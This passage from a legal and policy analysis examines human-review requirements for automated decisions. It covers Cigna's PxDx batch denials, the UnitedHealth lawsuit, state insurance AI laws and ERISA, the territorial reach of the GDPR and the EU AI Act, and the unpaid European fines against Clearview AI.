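Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna listed tests and procedures, along with the diagnoses that justified each one. Software compared doctors' bills with the list and turned down those that did not match. Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors on its staff, then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

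Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours. A company spreadsheet listed the number of PxDx cases each medical director had handled, which for one director was 121,000. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that these cases were all denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

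The savings came partly from avoiding real reviews. Former executives said an ordinary denial, which involves a nurse and a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars, about the price of many of the tests on the list. Cigna had therefore been paying such claims without looking at them. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim.

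If properly reviewing a claim for the nerve test costs more than $135, Cigna would save money by paying the claim without review. An effective review law would therefore lead Cigna to pay many of these claims without anyone reading them. That would help patients who needed the test, but Cigna would also pay for some useless tests. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed the system, made a similar point when he said manual reviews would add administrative expense to medicine.

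Appeals are a poor substitute for review. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. In one case, it refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. The patient, a physician, appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

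Cigna replied that the story misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. It said PxDx covered about 50 low-cost procedures, that the review happened after treatment and so denied nobody care, and that it automatically paid 94% of the claims. A doctor could resubmit a rejected claim with a corrected code, and doctors in Cigna's network were not supposed to bill patients for the refused amount.

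These are reasonable points about the harm. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, about 4.7 million claims (94%) went through quickly in the same two months. But the 94% figure isn't evidence that anyone reviewed the other 6%. Cigna says its medical directors review claims whose codes don't match, while Muney said no doctor or nurse reviewed them.

### The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth

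Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions because they were the ones using PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and the court held that an algorithm's decision did not become a director's just because the director "pushes the button". It added that a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

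The judge had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true, so he did not find that Cigna had broken the law. He also removed three patients from the claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had stated that the system never handled their cases. The patients had no evidence to the contrary, and the company held the records, as with Uber's drivers.

According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026. The two sides asked for a 29 October deadline for the patients' request to represent a wider class. Trial was set for 30 November 2027, and a second class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

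The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against UnitedHealth, filed on behalf of the estates of two patients, alleged that the insurer used a prediction tool, nH Predict, to override doctors and deny elderly patients nursing care after they left hospital. It also alleged that UnitedHealth knew the tool had a 90% error rate. No court has tested that claim. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says the tool only helps inform families and care providers about the care a patient may need, and is not used to decide coverage.

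These patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people. Federal law overrode several of their state-law claims, but their contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

UnitedHealth wanted the court to consider first whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named patients' own cases, but the court refused. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce documents on how the tool worked, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how managers rewarded and disciplined the staff who recommended care. The judge let UnitedHealth keep the source code secret.

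The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the tool in 2019. This fits the patients' account, but the insurer may have adopted stricter policies at the same time.

The patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, according to the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026). The patients say they overpaid for plans that lacked the promised review. In August, the parties were still arguing about a new defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that UnitedHealth raised the defence too late.

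Both cases depend heavily on promises in the insurers' own documents. An insurer can drop such promises, but not its legal duties, when it next rewrites its plans.

### What the clinician has to do

California already allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, also bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on those grounds. The clinician must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances, so signing without opening the file does not meet the requirement.

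Cigna's replies to ProPublica would not exempt PxDx from SB 1120. The law covers reviews that take place after treatment. Cigna also says that PxDx only matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI, but the law applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool".

The law sets no minimum time for a review, so an insurer could have its doctors open each file for 20 seconds and argue that they had considered it. The regulator can fine an insurer for each failure, but the law does not set the amount. If a token review saves $135 and the regulator detects one in 50, the fine would have to exceed $6,750 per detected review to remove the gain.

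Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. Illinois's law is about downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one billed. The table below shows whether a 1.2-second signature would satisfy each of the other laws.

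| State and year of passage | Main requirement | Would the signature be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | A clinician reviews and considers the recommendation, history and circumstances | No |
| Washington, 2026 | A licensed professional evaluates the same three things before denying care | No |
| Arizona, 2025 | A health care provider independently reviews the case before a denial | Almost certainly not |
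| Utah, 2026 | The reviewer uses independent medical judgment | Almost certainly not |
| Texas, 2025 | Software may not make an adverse decision "wholly or partly" | No, if the software's match counts as part of the decision |
| Maryland, 2025 | An AI tool must take account of medical history and individual circumstances | Not for an AI tool that only matches codes |
| Colorado, 2026 | A qualified professional reviews the case before a medical-necessity denial | Depends on what counts as review |
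| Iowa, 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the denial, and AI is not its sole basis | Depends on what counts as making it |
| Nebraska, 2025 | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial | Possibly |
| Alabama and Georgia, 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for a coverage decision | Possibly |

The weakest of these laws have the same problem as Article 22 of the GDPR, because an insurer can say that a doctor's signature means software was not the "sole" basis for the decision. A court could disregard the signature, as the judge in the Cigna case did, but it would have less statutory wording to rely on. Alabama's bill did not reserve the final decision for licensed clinicians, according to an analysis that Digitpatrox (2026) reposted.

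Texas's law has the strictest wording, but the American Medical Association notes that the law still allows software for "administrative support", and an insurer might describe code matching that way. Iowa's rule on denials, as the National Law Review describes it, concerns prior authorization, meaning approval before treatment, so it would not apply to PxDx, which reviews bills afterwards.

These laws may affect only a minority of insurers' current uses of AI. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* cites a survey in which about three in four health plans used AI to approve requests and only 8–12% used it to support denials. But the second figure depends on what insurers count as AI and as supporting a denial. Cigna says that PxDx is not AI, and UnitedHealth says that its tool does not decide coverage.

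### The plans outside state law

State review laws don't reach most workers with employer health coverage. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on benefits from private employers, overrides state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans. Its savings clause lets states keep regulating insurance, but its deemer clause prevents them from treating an employer's own plan as an insurer.

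The savings clause protected California's review rule in the Cigna case because the judge found that the rule was aimed at insurers and substantially affected how insurers and their customers share risk. He reached this finding partly because Californians could no longer accept software denials in exchange for a lower premium. The state could therefore enforce its rule for the insured plans in that case.

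Suppose two neighbours in Sacramento have the same Cigna card and the same blood test. One works for a company that buys insurance from Cigna. The other's employer has a self-funded plan, meaning it pays its workers' medical bills itself and hires Cigna only to run the plan. A Cigna doctor could deny both claims in the same batch, but SB 1120 would normally protect only the first neighbour.

The second neighbour still has some protection. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, as Becker's *Federal vs. state AI rules* notes. The judge in the Cigna case let patients sue under ERISA over the promise that a medical director would decide claims. A worker in a self-funded plan could use the same argument, but only if the plan's documents contain such a promise.

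KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026), from a health policy research organisation, found that 71% of covered workers were in self-funded plans. The largest share that states could reach by regulating insurers is therefore

100% − 71% = 29%

and only if every state passed a law. Employers cover almost 157 million people under 65. If workers' families are divided in the same way, about 46 million of them are in insured plans and 111 million are in self-funded ones.

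About 25% of covered workers in firms with 10 to 199 workers are in self-funded plans, compared with 85% in larger firms. A state law could therefore reach up to 75% of covered workers in the smaller firms but only 15% in the larger ones.

The 29% maximum may be too high because of level-funded plans, which combine a small self-funded part with insurance against large bills. These plans cover 38% of workers in small firms, but KFF counts only 25% of workers there as self-funded, so it must count some workers in level-funded plans as insured. If all level-funded plans are legally self-funded, the maximum falls to between 20% and 26%, depending on how many of their workers KFF already counts as self-funded.

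Public employers have the opposite effect on the figure. KFF's survey includes state and local governments. ERISA does not cover their plans, so states can regulate them even when they are self-funded. Washington's law covers such plans, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*. States also regulate insurance that people buy for themselves, which this calculation excludes.

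A state law could also affect plans beyond its legal reach if an insurer decides that one review process for all its customers is simpler than two. But a company that already sorts claims by diagnosis can easily sort them by type of plan, and Cigna says the savings from PxDx go to its clients, including employers. A self-funded employer that cares mostly about cost may therefore prefer the faster denials.

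### Why employers fund their own plans

The states' lack of reach here is mostly a coverage gap, because self-funding was common long before states wrote rules for AI. KFF's *Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2025) put the self-funded share at 67%, when most of the state laws had not yet passed.

The rise to 71% is weak evidence that employers are switching to self-funded plans to avoid these laws. Small firms have the most room to switch, since most of their workers are still in plans that KFF counts as insured, but the share of their workers in self-funded plans fell from 27% to 25%, while the share at larger firms rose from 80% to 85%. Year-to-year changes of this size may also partly reflect which firms answered the survey.

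An employer would also save very little by escaping a review law alone. If each of the 50 procedures on Cigna's list saved as much as the nerve test, PxDx would save $120 million a year. Spread over the 18 million people in plans that Cigna insured or ran, that is less than $7 each, or about 0.07% of the average $9,804 premium for a single worker. The nerve test may not be typical, and Muney believes PxDx has saved billions over the years. But even ten times this saving would be a weak reason to take on the risk of paying workers' medical bills.

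Better evidence exists that some small employers choose their plans to avoid rules other than physician review. KFF notes that level-funded plans, unlike insured ones, may set prices according to workers' health and need not cover all the "essential health benefits". A small firm with healthy staff can save far more this way than by avoiding physician review. KFF's summary does not give employers' reasons, so the number that switched for these savings cannot be determined from it.

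A review law covers fewer people whenever an employer leaves the insured market, whatever the employer's motive. Researchers could test whether the laws cause employers to leave, and estimate a leakage rate, by comparing changes in self-funding between states that passed such laws and states that did not. Illinois would be a useful case because its downcoding law expressly excludes self-insured ERISA plans and doesn't take effect until 2028.

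### The federal rule for Medicare Advantage

States also have little power over Medicare Advantage, as the patients suing UnitedHealth discovered, but the federal government has its own review rule for these plans. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department, since January 2024 they have had to base decisions on the patient's individual circumstances and have a clinician review denials. Signing a denial in 1.2 seconds without opening the file would not satisfy that rule. The rule applies nationwide, so an insurer can't avoid it by moving to another state.

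Congress could close most of the gap that ERISA leaves by imposing the same duty on self-funded employer plans. As of May 2026 it had not passed any significant law on AI in health care, according to Holland & Knight (2026). KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes how the Trump administration has instead proposed a federal policy that would override many state AI laws. That could limit what states can require even of insured plans, although California's older rule might survive because it requires a clinician without mentioning software.

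A national rule also makes patients more dependent on a single federal regulator. If that regulator is slow to act, Medicare Advantage members may have few other options, because federal law blocked much of the UnitedHealth patients' state-law case. That lawsuit began less than two months before the federal review rule took effect, so even a verdict in 2028 may provide little evidence of whether the rule has changed how insurers use such tools.

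## Moving decisions abroad and the EU AI Act's rule on outputs

An American employer can avoid a state's review law by funding its own health plan, without moving anything across a border. An international company can change which law applies to its customers almost as easily, by changing which subsidiary signs their contracts. Facebook did this in spring 2018, just before the GDPR took effect.

### Facebook's new contracts

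At the time, every Facebook user outside the United States and Canada had a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary. Article 3(1) of the GDPR covers personal data that a company processes in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, wherever the processing takes place. It would therefore have protected Facebook's users in Lagos as well as those in Berlin.

Facebook rewrote its terms so that only Europeans kept their contract with the Irish company, while everyone else outside North America got one with Facebook Inc. in California. A Reuters report in The Irish Times, *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR*, gave the company's user numbers as 370 million in Europe and 1.52 billion in the regions that moved. About 80% of the people whom the GDPR would have covered through the Irish company therefore lost that coverage before the law took effect.

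The users stayed in their own countries and kept the same app, and only the company they had a contract with changed. But those outside Europe could no longer complain to the Irish regulator or sue in Irish courts. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher at University College London, said that more lenient American law would now govern their data, giving Facebook more freedom with information such as browsing history.

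Facebook said it applied "the same privacy protections everywhere", whichever company a user had a contract with. It said it made the change because EU law requires particular language in privacy notices, including terms for the legal basis of processing that do not exist in American law. EU law does require this, but Facebook had to write those notices for its European users anyway, so avoiding them elsewhere can't have saved much. It seems more likely that Facebook wanted to reduce its legal exposure. BetaNews' *Facebook sneakily shifts data of 1.5 billion users away from Europe* (2018) also pointed out that Facebook had earlier promised the world GDPR "controls", not GDPR "protections".

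The move reduced the number of people who could complain and the amount of conduct that could lead to a fine. The maximum fine did not change, because it depends on the whole company's worldwide revenue. In the escape condition from the first section, p fell while F stayed the same, and K was little more than the cost of new terms of service.

Still, it is debatable whether EU law should have governed a Nigerian user's data at all. It would have covered her only because Facebook had set up an Irish subsidiary in 2008 and taken advantage of Ireland's low corporate taxes. The 80% figure is not a leakage rate either, since Facebook may have given her the same privacy settings as a user in Berlin, but she certainly lost a European regulator who could check whether it had.

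LinkedIn made a similar change that spring. In December 2020 Facebook announced that its British users would also move to the Californian company after Brexit, as Google had already done with its own. *Facebook to move UK users to California terms, avoiding EU privacy rules* (2020) cites people familiar with the company, who told Reuters that the strictness of the EU's rules was part of the reason. But Britain had kept its own version of the GDPR, and Facebook conceded that its protections "will also apply", according to Jersey Evening Post's *Facebook’s UK users to be overseen by firm’s US HQ after Brexit* (2020). Changing the contracting company therefore achieves much less when the law in the users' own country covers them whoever signs the contract.

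### When strict rules spread

Companies often do the opposite and apply the strictest large market's rule everywhere. Scholars call this the Brussels effect, an idea VoxEU credits to Bradford's 2012 work. *Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) compared the privacy policies on companies' American and European websites and found that 75% of companies used the same policy for both. The results are consistent with companies finding it expensive to follow different standards in different parts of the business.

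Behaviour changed as well as policies. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. The sites substantially reduced their connections to outside web technology companies, including sites that the GDPR did not bind. Some of that reduction may have come from technology companies changing their products for everyone, and six months is too short to show whether it lasted.

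A firm has a financial reason to apply the strict rule everywhere when

D > m·c

where D is the extra cost of running two procedures, m the number of decisions outside the strict market, and c the cost of applying the strict rule to each of them. Once Facebook's engineers had built privacy settings for Europe, offering them to another user cost almost nothing, so c was close to zero. Legal liability, on the other hand, grows with the number of users, and a second set of terms is cheap. Facebook could therefore offer the settings worldwide while limiting the liability to Europe.

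A lender that extended human review to its two million annual applications from outside the EU would pay €6 million a year at €3 per review, probably far more than the cost of a separate procedure for Europeans. But a provider that has already built a stop button and a log into its software to comply with the AI Act has little reason to remove them for customers elsewhere. The Brussels effect is therefore more likely to spread the Act's design requirements than its requirement that deployers assign trained people to oversight.

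Foreign governments could also copy the Act. However, the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, which focuses on malicious uses of AI, argues that the Act has "limited exportability" because it relies on other EU laws to fill its gaps, and other countries may not have equivalents.

### When an output is "used in the Union"

Changing the contracting company would not be enough to escape the AI Act. Article 2(1), reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, covers providers anywhere that put a system on the EU market and deployers located in the EU. Point (c) adds providers and deployers in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

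Point (c) exists because of outsourcing. The European Commission's *Recital 22* describes a firm in the EU that hires a contractor abroad for work that a high-risk AI system will perform. For example, a French bank might send its customers' data to a contractor in India, which runs a credit model there and returns the scores. Because nobody has sold or run the model in the EU, neither its provider nor the contractor would be covered without point (c). The rule's stated purposes are to prevent circumvention and to protect people in the Union. The recital makes an exception for foreign police and judicial authorities that cooperate with the EU under agreements with adequate safeguards.

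The recital refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", but the article requires only that someone uses it there. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (Hickman and Harper, 2024) shows how far a literal reading of the article could go. In its example, a British design company uses an AI image generator to make a logo for a Moroccan customer, who later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. On that reading, the Act covers the British company, although it knew nothing about the French office. Even a contract banning the customer from using the logo in the EU would not protect the company if the customer broke it.

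This reading would have little effect on the designer, since a logo generator is not a high-risk system. But it would also apply to a foreign company whose hiring or lending software affected someone in the EU without the company's knowledge.

In July 2026 the Commission rejected this reading, but only for the Act's transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes. Under its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" use in the EU should not by itself bring a foreign provider under those duties. A foreign deployer is covered if it foresees that its output will reach the EU, as when it posts a deepfake on the open internet. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act — Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026) lists this passage among the changes from the May draft.

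The guidelines are not binding, so a court could still read point (c) literally for high-risk systems, for which duties begin in December 2027. But it would be odd for the same words to mean something different for a credit score than for a deepfake.

Intent matters more for providers than for deployers that make decisions about people. An American vendor may sell a hiring tool to an American company without knowing that the company will use it to fill a job in France, whereas a lender that refuses an applicant in Paris normally knows where she lives.

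In *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, the legal scholar Benedikt Bartylla argues that making this vendor liable would be disproportionate if it had taken every reasonable step to keep its output out of the EU, such as adding warnings to the system. Bartylla is right that the vendor cannot control its customer. But warnings are so easy to add that every vendor would add one, and only the customer would then have duties under the Act. A court should at least check whether the vendor's advertising contradicts the warning, as the Commission proposes to do when a provider says that its system is not meant for use in hiring.

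### A head office that screens applicants

Bartylla distinguishes between outsourcing, as in the recital, and offshoring, in which a firm abroad runs the system for itself. Under Bartylla's test for outsourcing, the European client's use of the results counts as use in the Union if the contractor would have placed the system on the EU market by supplying it to the client instead of the results. The French bank's scores would clearly meet this test.

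Offshoring is a harder case because the output may never leave the foreign office. For example, a manufacturer in Chicago might need an engineer for its subsidiary in Lyon. The head office receives 800 applications, ranks them with an American tool that has never been sold in the EU, and chooses the engineer itself. The subsidiary gets the engineer but never sees the ranking, so the company could say that it used the output only in Chicago.

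Bartylla proposes a test with three parts for such cases:

- If the system controls a physical environment, such as the temperature in a server farm, its output is used where that environment is.
- If another EU law already regulates the activity and addresses similar risks, the output is used in the EU only when that law's own territorial rules cover the activity.
- If neither applies, as with software for arbitration, the output is used where the affected person is.

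EU anti-discrimination law regulates hiring, and the GDPR regulates the use of applicants' data. Both very probably apply to the manufacturer's ranking, because the job is in Lyon and the head office is processing the applications in the context of its Lyon subsidiary's activities. If they do, the ranking counts as used in the Union, even though it controls no physical environment and nobody in Lyon has seen it.

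A simpler test would always depend on where the affected person is. For the job in Lyon, it gives the same result as Bartylla's test if the applicant lives in Lyon, but not if she lives in Casablanca. The Act would not cover her application from Casablanca under the simpler test, but it probably would under Bartylla's because the job is in Lyon. If someone in Lyon applied for a job in Chicago, the simpler test would bring the employer under the Act, whereas Bartylla's probably would not if the employer had no connection with the EU.

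The recital gives the simpler test some support, because one of its stated purposes is to protect "natural persons located in the Union". Article 2(1)(g) also applies the Act to affected people in the Union. Bartylla replies that the European Parliament, which introduced this provision, had expressly limited it to systems on the EU market or in service there, so a person's location alone was not meant to bring a foreign system under the Act. But the final text omits that limit. Bartylla sees no evidence that lawmakers changed their minds, but a court could give more weight to the words they adopted.

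Bartylla's test is predictable, since a foreign employer or bank may already know whether other EU laws apply to it. But any gaps in those laws would also become gaps in the AI Act. EU banking rules, for example, do not cover a relationship that the customer alone initiated with a foreign bank, which lawyers call reverse solicitation. A lender abroad could wait for people in France to find its website and then argue that its credit model was outside the AI Act too. The argument would fail if the lender had advertised there, so a regulator would have to examine the lender's marketing as well as its software.

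### A recruiter in the middle

A further difficulty is the scheme that Yew and colleagues describe, in which an employee abroad stands between the software and the European customer. In the Lyon example, a recruiter in Chicago looks at the ranking, picks five people and emails their names to Lyon as her own recommendation. The managers in Lyon then choose one of the five. The company says they used a person's advice, not the output of an AI system.

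The Act's wording gives this argument some support. Point (c) requires output "produced by the AI system", and a recital cannot extend an article beyond the article's own terms. If the recruiter read all 800 applications and treated the ranking as one opinion among several, the company could reasonably say that the recommendation was hers.

But reading 800 applications for five minutes each takes about 67 hours and costs €2,400 at the earlier rate of €36 an hour. This is more work than the Act would normally involve, because its oversight rules do not require a review of every application. The scheme mostly saves money when the recruiter reads only a few files. If she opens only the top 20, the software alone has rejected the other 780 applicants, and she has made no recommendation about them that could replace its output.

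Other parts of the Act also count against the company. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI covers only systems that interact with them "directly". According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this excludes systems that communicate through a human intermediary. Point (c) omits the word "directly", which suggests that lawmakers did not intend an intermediary to matter there. The Act does make an exception for some AI-generated texts that have undergone human review, but the Commission says that "superficial, solely formal, or procedural checks" are not enough.

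The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems likewise contain no "human-in-the-loop exemption", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). The guidelines support the argument only by analogy, because they concern a system's risk category and not its location. Bartylla's test leads to the same result more directly, because using a recruiter in Chicago does not change where the job is.

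A regulator might not need point (c) if the Lyon subsidiary is a deployer. In its July guidelines, the European Commission defines a deployer as whoever is responsible for deciding to use a system and how to use it, even without technical control. A firm also remains the deployer when a contractor operates the system on its behalf and under its control. If the managers in Lyon asked the head office to rank their applicants with the tool, their company would probably be a deployer in the EU.

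If they asked only for five good candidates, they would be more like the company in one of the Commission's examples, which orders an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI. That company is not a deployer. The distinction gives a corporate group a reason to tell its European subsidiaries as little as possible about how it chooses their staff.

The recruiter in the middle looks like a weak defence unless she does real work. But to show that she did not, a French authority would need her emails and the tool's logs, which are in Chicago. Even with that evidence, it would face the problem of collecting a fine from a company abroad.

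### A decision in London about someone in Paris

Britain is an obvious place to move automated decisions about Europeans. It is close, and its data protection law still resembles the EU's. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also lifted most of the restrictions that Article 22 of the EU's GDPR still places on when a firm may automate a decision.

Article 3(2) of the GDPR covers firms with no office in the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there. Hickman and Harper consider this test reasonably narrow compared with point (c) of the AI Act, because the firm must have directed its activity at people in the EU. Having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough.

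British law has its own version of Article 3, so it also covers decisions that a firm makes at its London office about people abroad. The table shows which laws would cover a loan decision made in London about someone in Paris. The AI Act column assumes that the lender uses a credit-scoring system the Act classifies as high-risk and that the Act's duties have taken effect.

| Situation | EU GDPR | British data law | AI Act |
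|---|---|---|---|
| A British lender advertises loans in France | Yes, because it offers a service there | Yes | Yes |
| A Parisian applies unprompted to a lender that markets only in Britain | Probably not | Yes | Unclear; probably not under Bartylla's test |
| A French lender has its London office make the decision | Yes, because the lender is in the EU | Yes | Yes |

When both data protection laws apply, a lender in practice has to follow the stricter one. British law allows automation but does not require it, so the lender can follow the EU's rule without breaking Britain's. A French lender therefore gains nothing under Article 22 by moving its decisions to London. The British lender that markets only at home can use the looser rule, but it gives up advertising to French customers.

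A lender that escaped the EU's rule would still save little on reviewers. If it can show that an automated decision is necessary for a loan contract, the GDPR requires human intervention only when the applicant asks for it, and British law requires much the same. The British reform matters more to a firm that has no contract with the person, such as a credit bureau.

The GDPR seems to leave only a small gap for a bureau in London that scores Parisians for a French lender. The bureau could argue that it is outside the GDPR because it offers those people nothing, which might seem to revive the split between scorer and lender that the Court of Justice rejected in the SCHUFA case. But if it keeps records of their missed payments, it is arguably monitoring their behaviour, which would bring it under the GDPR. If it only runs the lender's data through a model on the lender's instructions, the lender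 remains responsible under the GDPR. The AI Act should close most of the remaining gap, because a French lender's use of a British score is the kind of outsourcing that Recital 22 describes. The Act also places duties on the company that built the model, which the GDPR does only if that company handles the personal data itself.

The difference between the two regimes may also shrink. If the Commission's proposed rewrite of Article 22 becomes law, firms in the EU will find it easier to automate decisions connected with contracts and will have less reason to move those decisions to London.

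### Reviewers stationed abroad

A firm can also keep the decision at home and move the reviewer. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of the people who advise its cars work abroad. Waymo's head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote to Senator Edward Markey (2026) that about 70 of these agents were on duty at any time and that roughly half of its agents were in the Philippines. They answer when a car asks for help, and the car can reject their advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office, found that Waymo was the only one of seven companies to use overseas staff, who need a Philippine driving licence but not an American one. It also reported that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information, though it did not establish where that agent was. No federal standard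 governed this work, so Waymo was not escaping an oversight mandate. But the AI Act sets no rule about where overseers work, so a bank or employer could also station its reviewers abroad, as Uber did in Kraków. Markey has announced a bill that would set standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff. For reviewers of loans or job applications, qualifications seem the more useful requirement, provided the home regulator can obtain their records.

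## Clearview AI and fines against a provider abroad

Clearview AI is an American company that copies photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Its dispute with European regulators is about facial recognition and data protection, not mandatory human review of decisions. It matters for oversight mandates because it tests whether regulators can enforce a law against an AI provider with no office, and apparently no assets, in their territory.

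Lawyers distinguish the power to make a rule apply abroad from the power to enforce it there. The EU can write laws that cover foreign firms, as it did with the GDPR's rule on monitoring people in Europe and the AI Act's rule on outputs used in the Union, but it mostly cannot enforce those laws outside its own territory. A Dutch official cannot freeze a bank account in New York without American help, and American courts generally do not enforce other countries' fines.

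### Six decisions and no reported payment

Six European authorities ruled against Clearview between 2022 and 2024. The dates and most of the amounts below come from PPC Land. CyberInsider reports that, outside Britain, the company neither paid the fines nor stopped processing Europeans' data.

| Country | Date | Penalty | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | None reported |
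| Britain | May 2022 | £7,552,800, then about €9 million | Under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | None reported |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €100,000 for each day of delay in obeying an order to delete data | None reported |
| Austria | May 2023 | No fine, but an order to delete the complainant's data | Not applicable |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for continued breaches | None reported |

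The four EU fines total €90.5 million. The Austrian privacy group noyb puts the figure at roughly €100 million, which may include later penalties for non-compliance, such as one that France imposed in May 2023. Werner (2024) noted in an update to *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection* that the extra Dutch penalty was also accruing by mid-2025.

Clearview called the Dutch decision unlawful and "unenforceable", according to Tech Monitor. It never tested in court whether the decision was unlawful, because it did not object and so lost the right to appeal, as Privacy Laws & Business reports in *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. The decision has not been enforced so far.

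A company can leave a fine unpaid and still be within a regulator's reach. Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, or 0.4%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). But those fines become payable only once a court confirms them, and companies such as Google and Meta have large Irish subsidiaries that can then be made to pay. Uber, an American company with its European headquarters in Amsterdam, is in the same position. Collecting from these companies is slow, but even a final decision against Clearview leaves the regulator with nothing to seize.

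In the escape condition from the first section, the expected fine p·F therefore becomes

d·r·F

where d is the chance that a regulator imposes the fine and r is the share of it that the regulator collects. For Clearview in the EU, d has been high and r has apparently been zero. The French daily penalty would add €36.5 million a year on paper, but it costs Clearview nothing while nobody can collect it. The AI Act's ban on building facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping, in force since February 2025, carries even larger fines and has the same weakness.

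The fines do not seem to have slowed the company down. Its database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022, and the company reported more than 60 billion three years later.

Clearview did change its product for one American state, Illinois. After a settlement on 4 May 2022, it blocked searches of photos located there and stopped creating facial codes from images whose data pointed to the state. British judges later called these steps voluntary, but American courts can enforce a settlement against an American company. The filter was also crude. Clearview estimated in January 2022 that only 2% of its images carried location data, so the filter could have missed most photos of people in Illinois unless a web address or server revealed the location.

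### Whether British law covers Clearview

Clearview appealed only in Britain, where the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had fined it and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. The ICO listed Article 22 of the GDPR among the provisions Clearview had breached, but the tribunals have so far decided only whether the ICO had jurisdiction.

Since Clearview has no British office, the ICO relied on the part of the GDPR that covers processing "related to" monitoring people's behaviour. The company answered with three arguments:

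- It monitors nobody, because its software only collects and matches pictures and no employee watches the people in them.
- Any monitoring is the work of its customers, and their conduct cannot bring Clearview under the law.
- Those customers are foreign police and security agencies, so regulating the tool would mean regulating foreign states "by the back door".

The First-tier Tribunal ruled for Clearview in October 2023. It agreed that Clearview did not itself monitor people, but rejected the second argument because customers could not do their monitoring without the database. Clearview won because the tribunal held that work for foreign governments fell outside the GDPR.

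Two years later, in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), the Upper Tribunal overturned that decision and rejected all three arguments. The judges held that automated collection and sorting can count as monitoring, even if no human is watching, when someone may later use the data to profile a person. A company therefore does not fall outside this part of the GDPR just because its monitoring is fully automated.

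The argument about foreign states failed largely because Clearview had said elsewhere that it was independent of its customers and not their agent. It had said this because it wanted the monitoring to be treated as theirs alone. State immunity protects states and those who act as their agents, and the judges knew of no authority that gave it to an independent company selling a service commercially.

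Clearview's lawyer also cited a principle that British laws should not normally be read as covering foreigners abroad, partly because this would be "futile in practice". The Upper Tribunal replied that the GDPR expressly applies abroad. That is a good answer about what the law covers, but it doesn't make the fine easier to collect.

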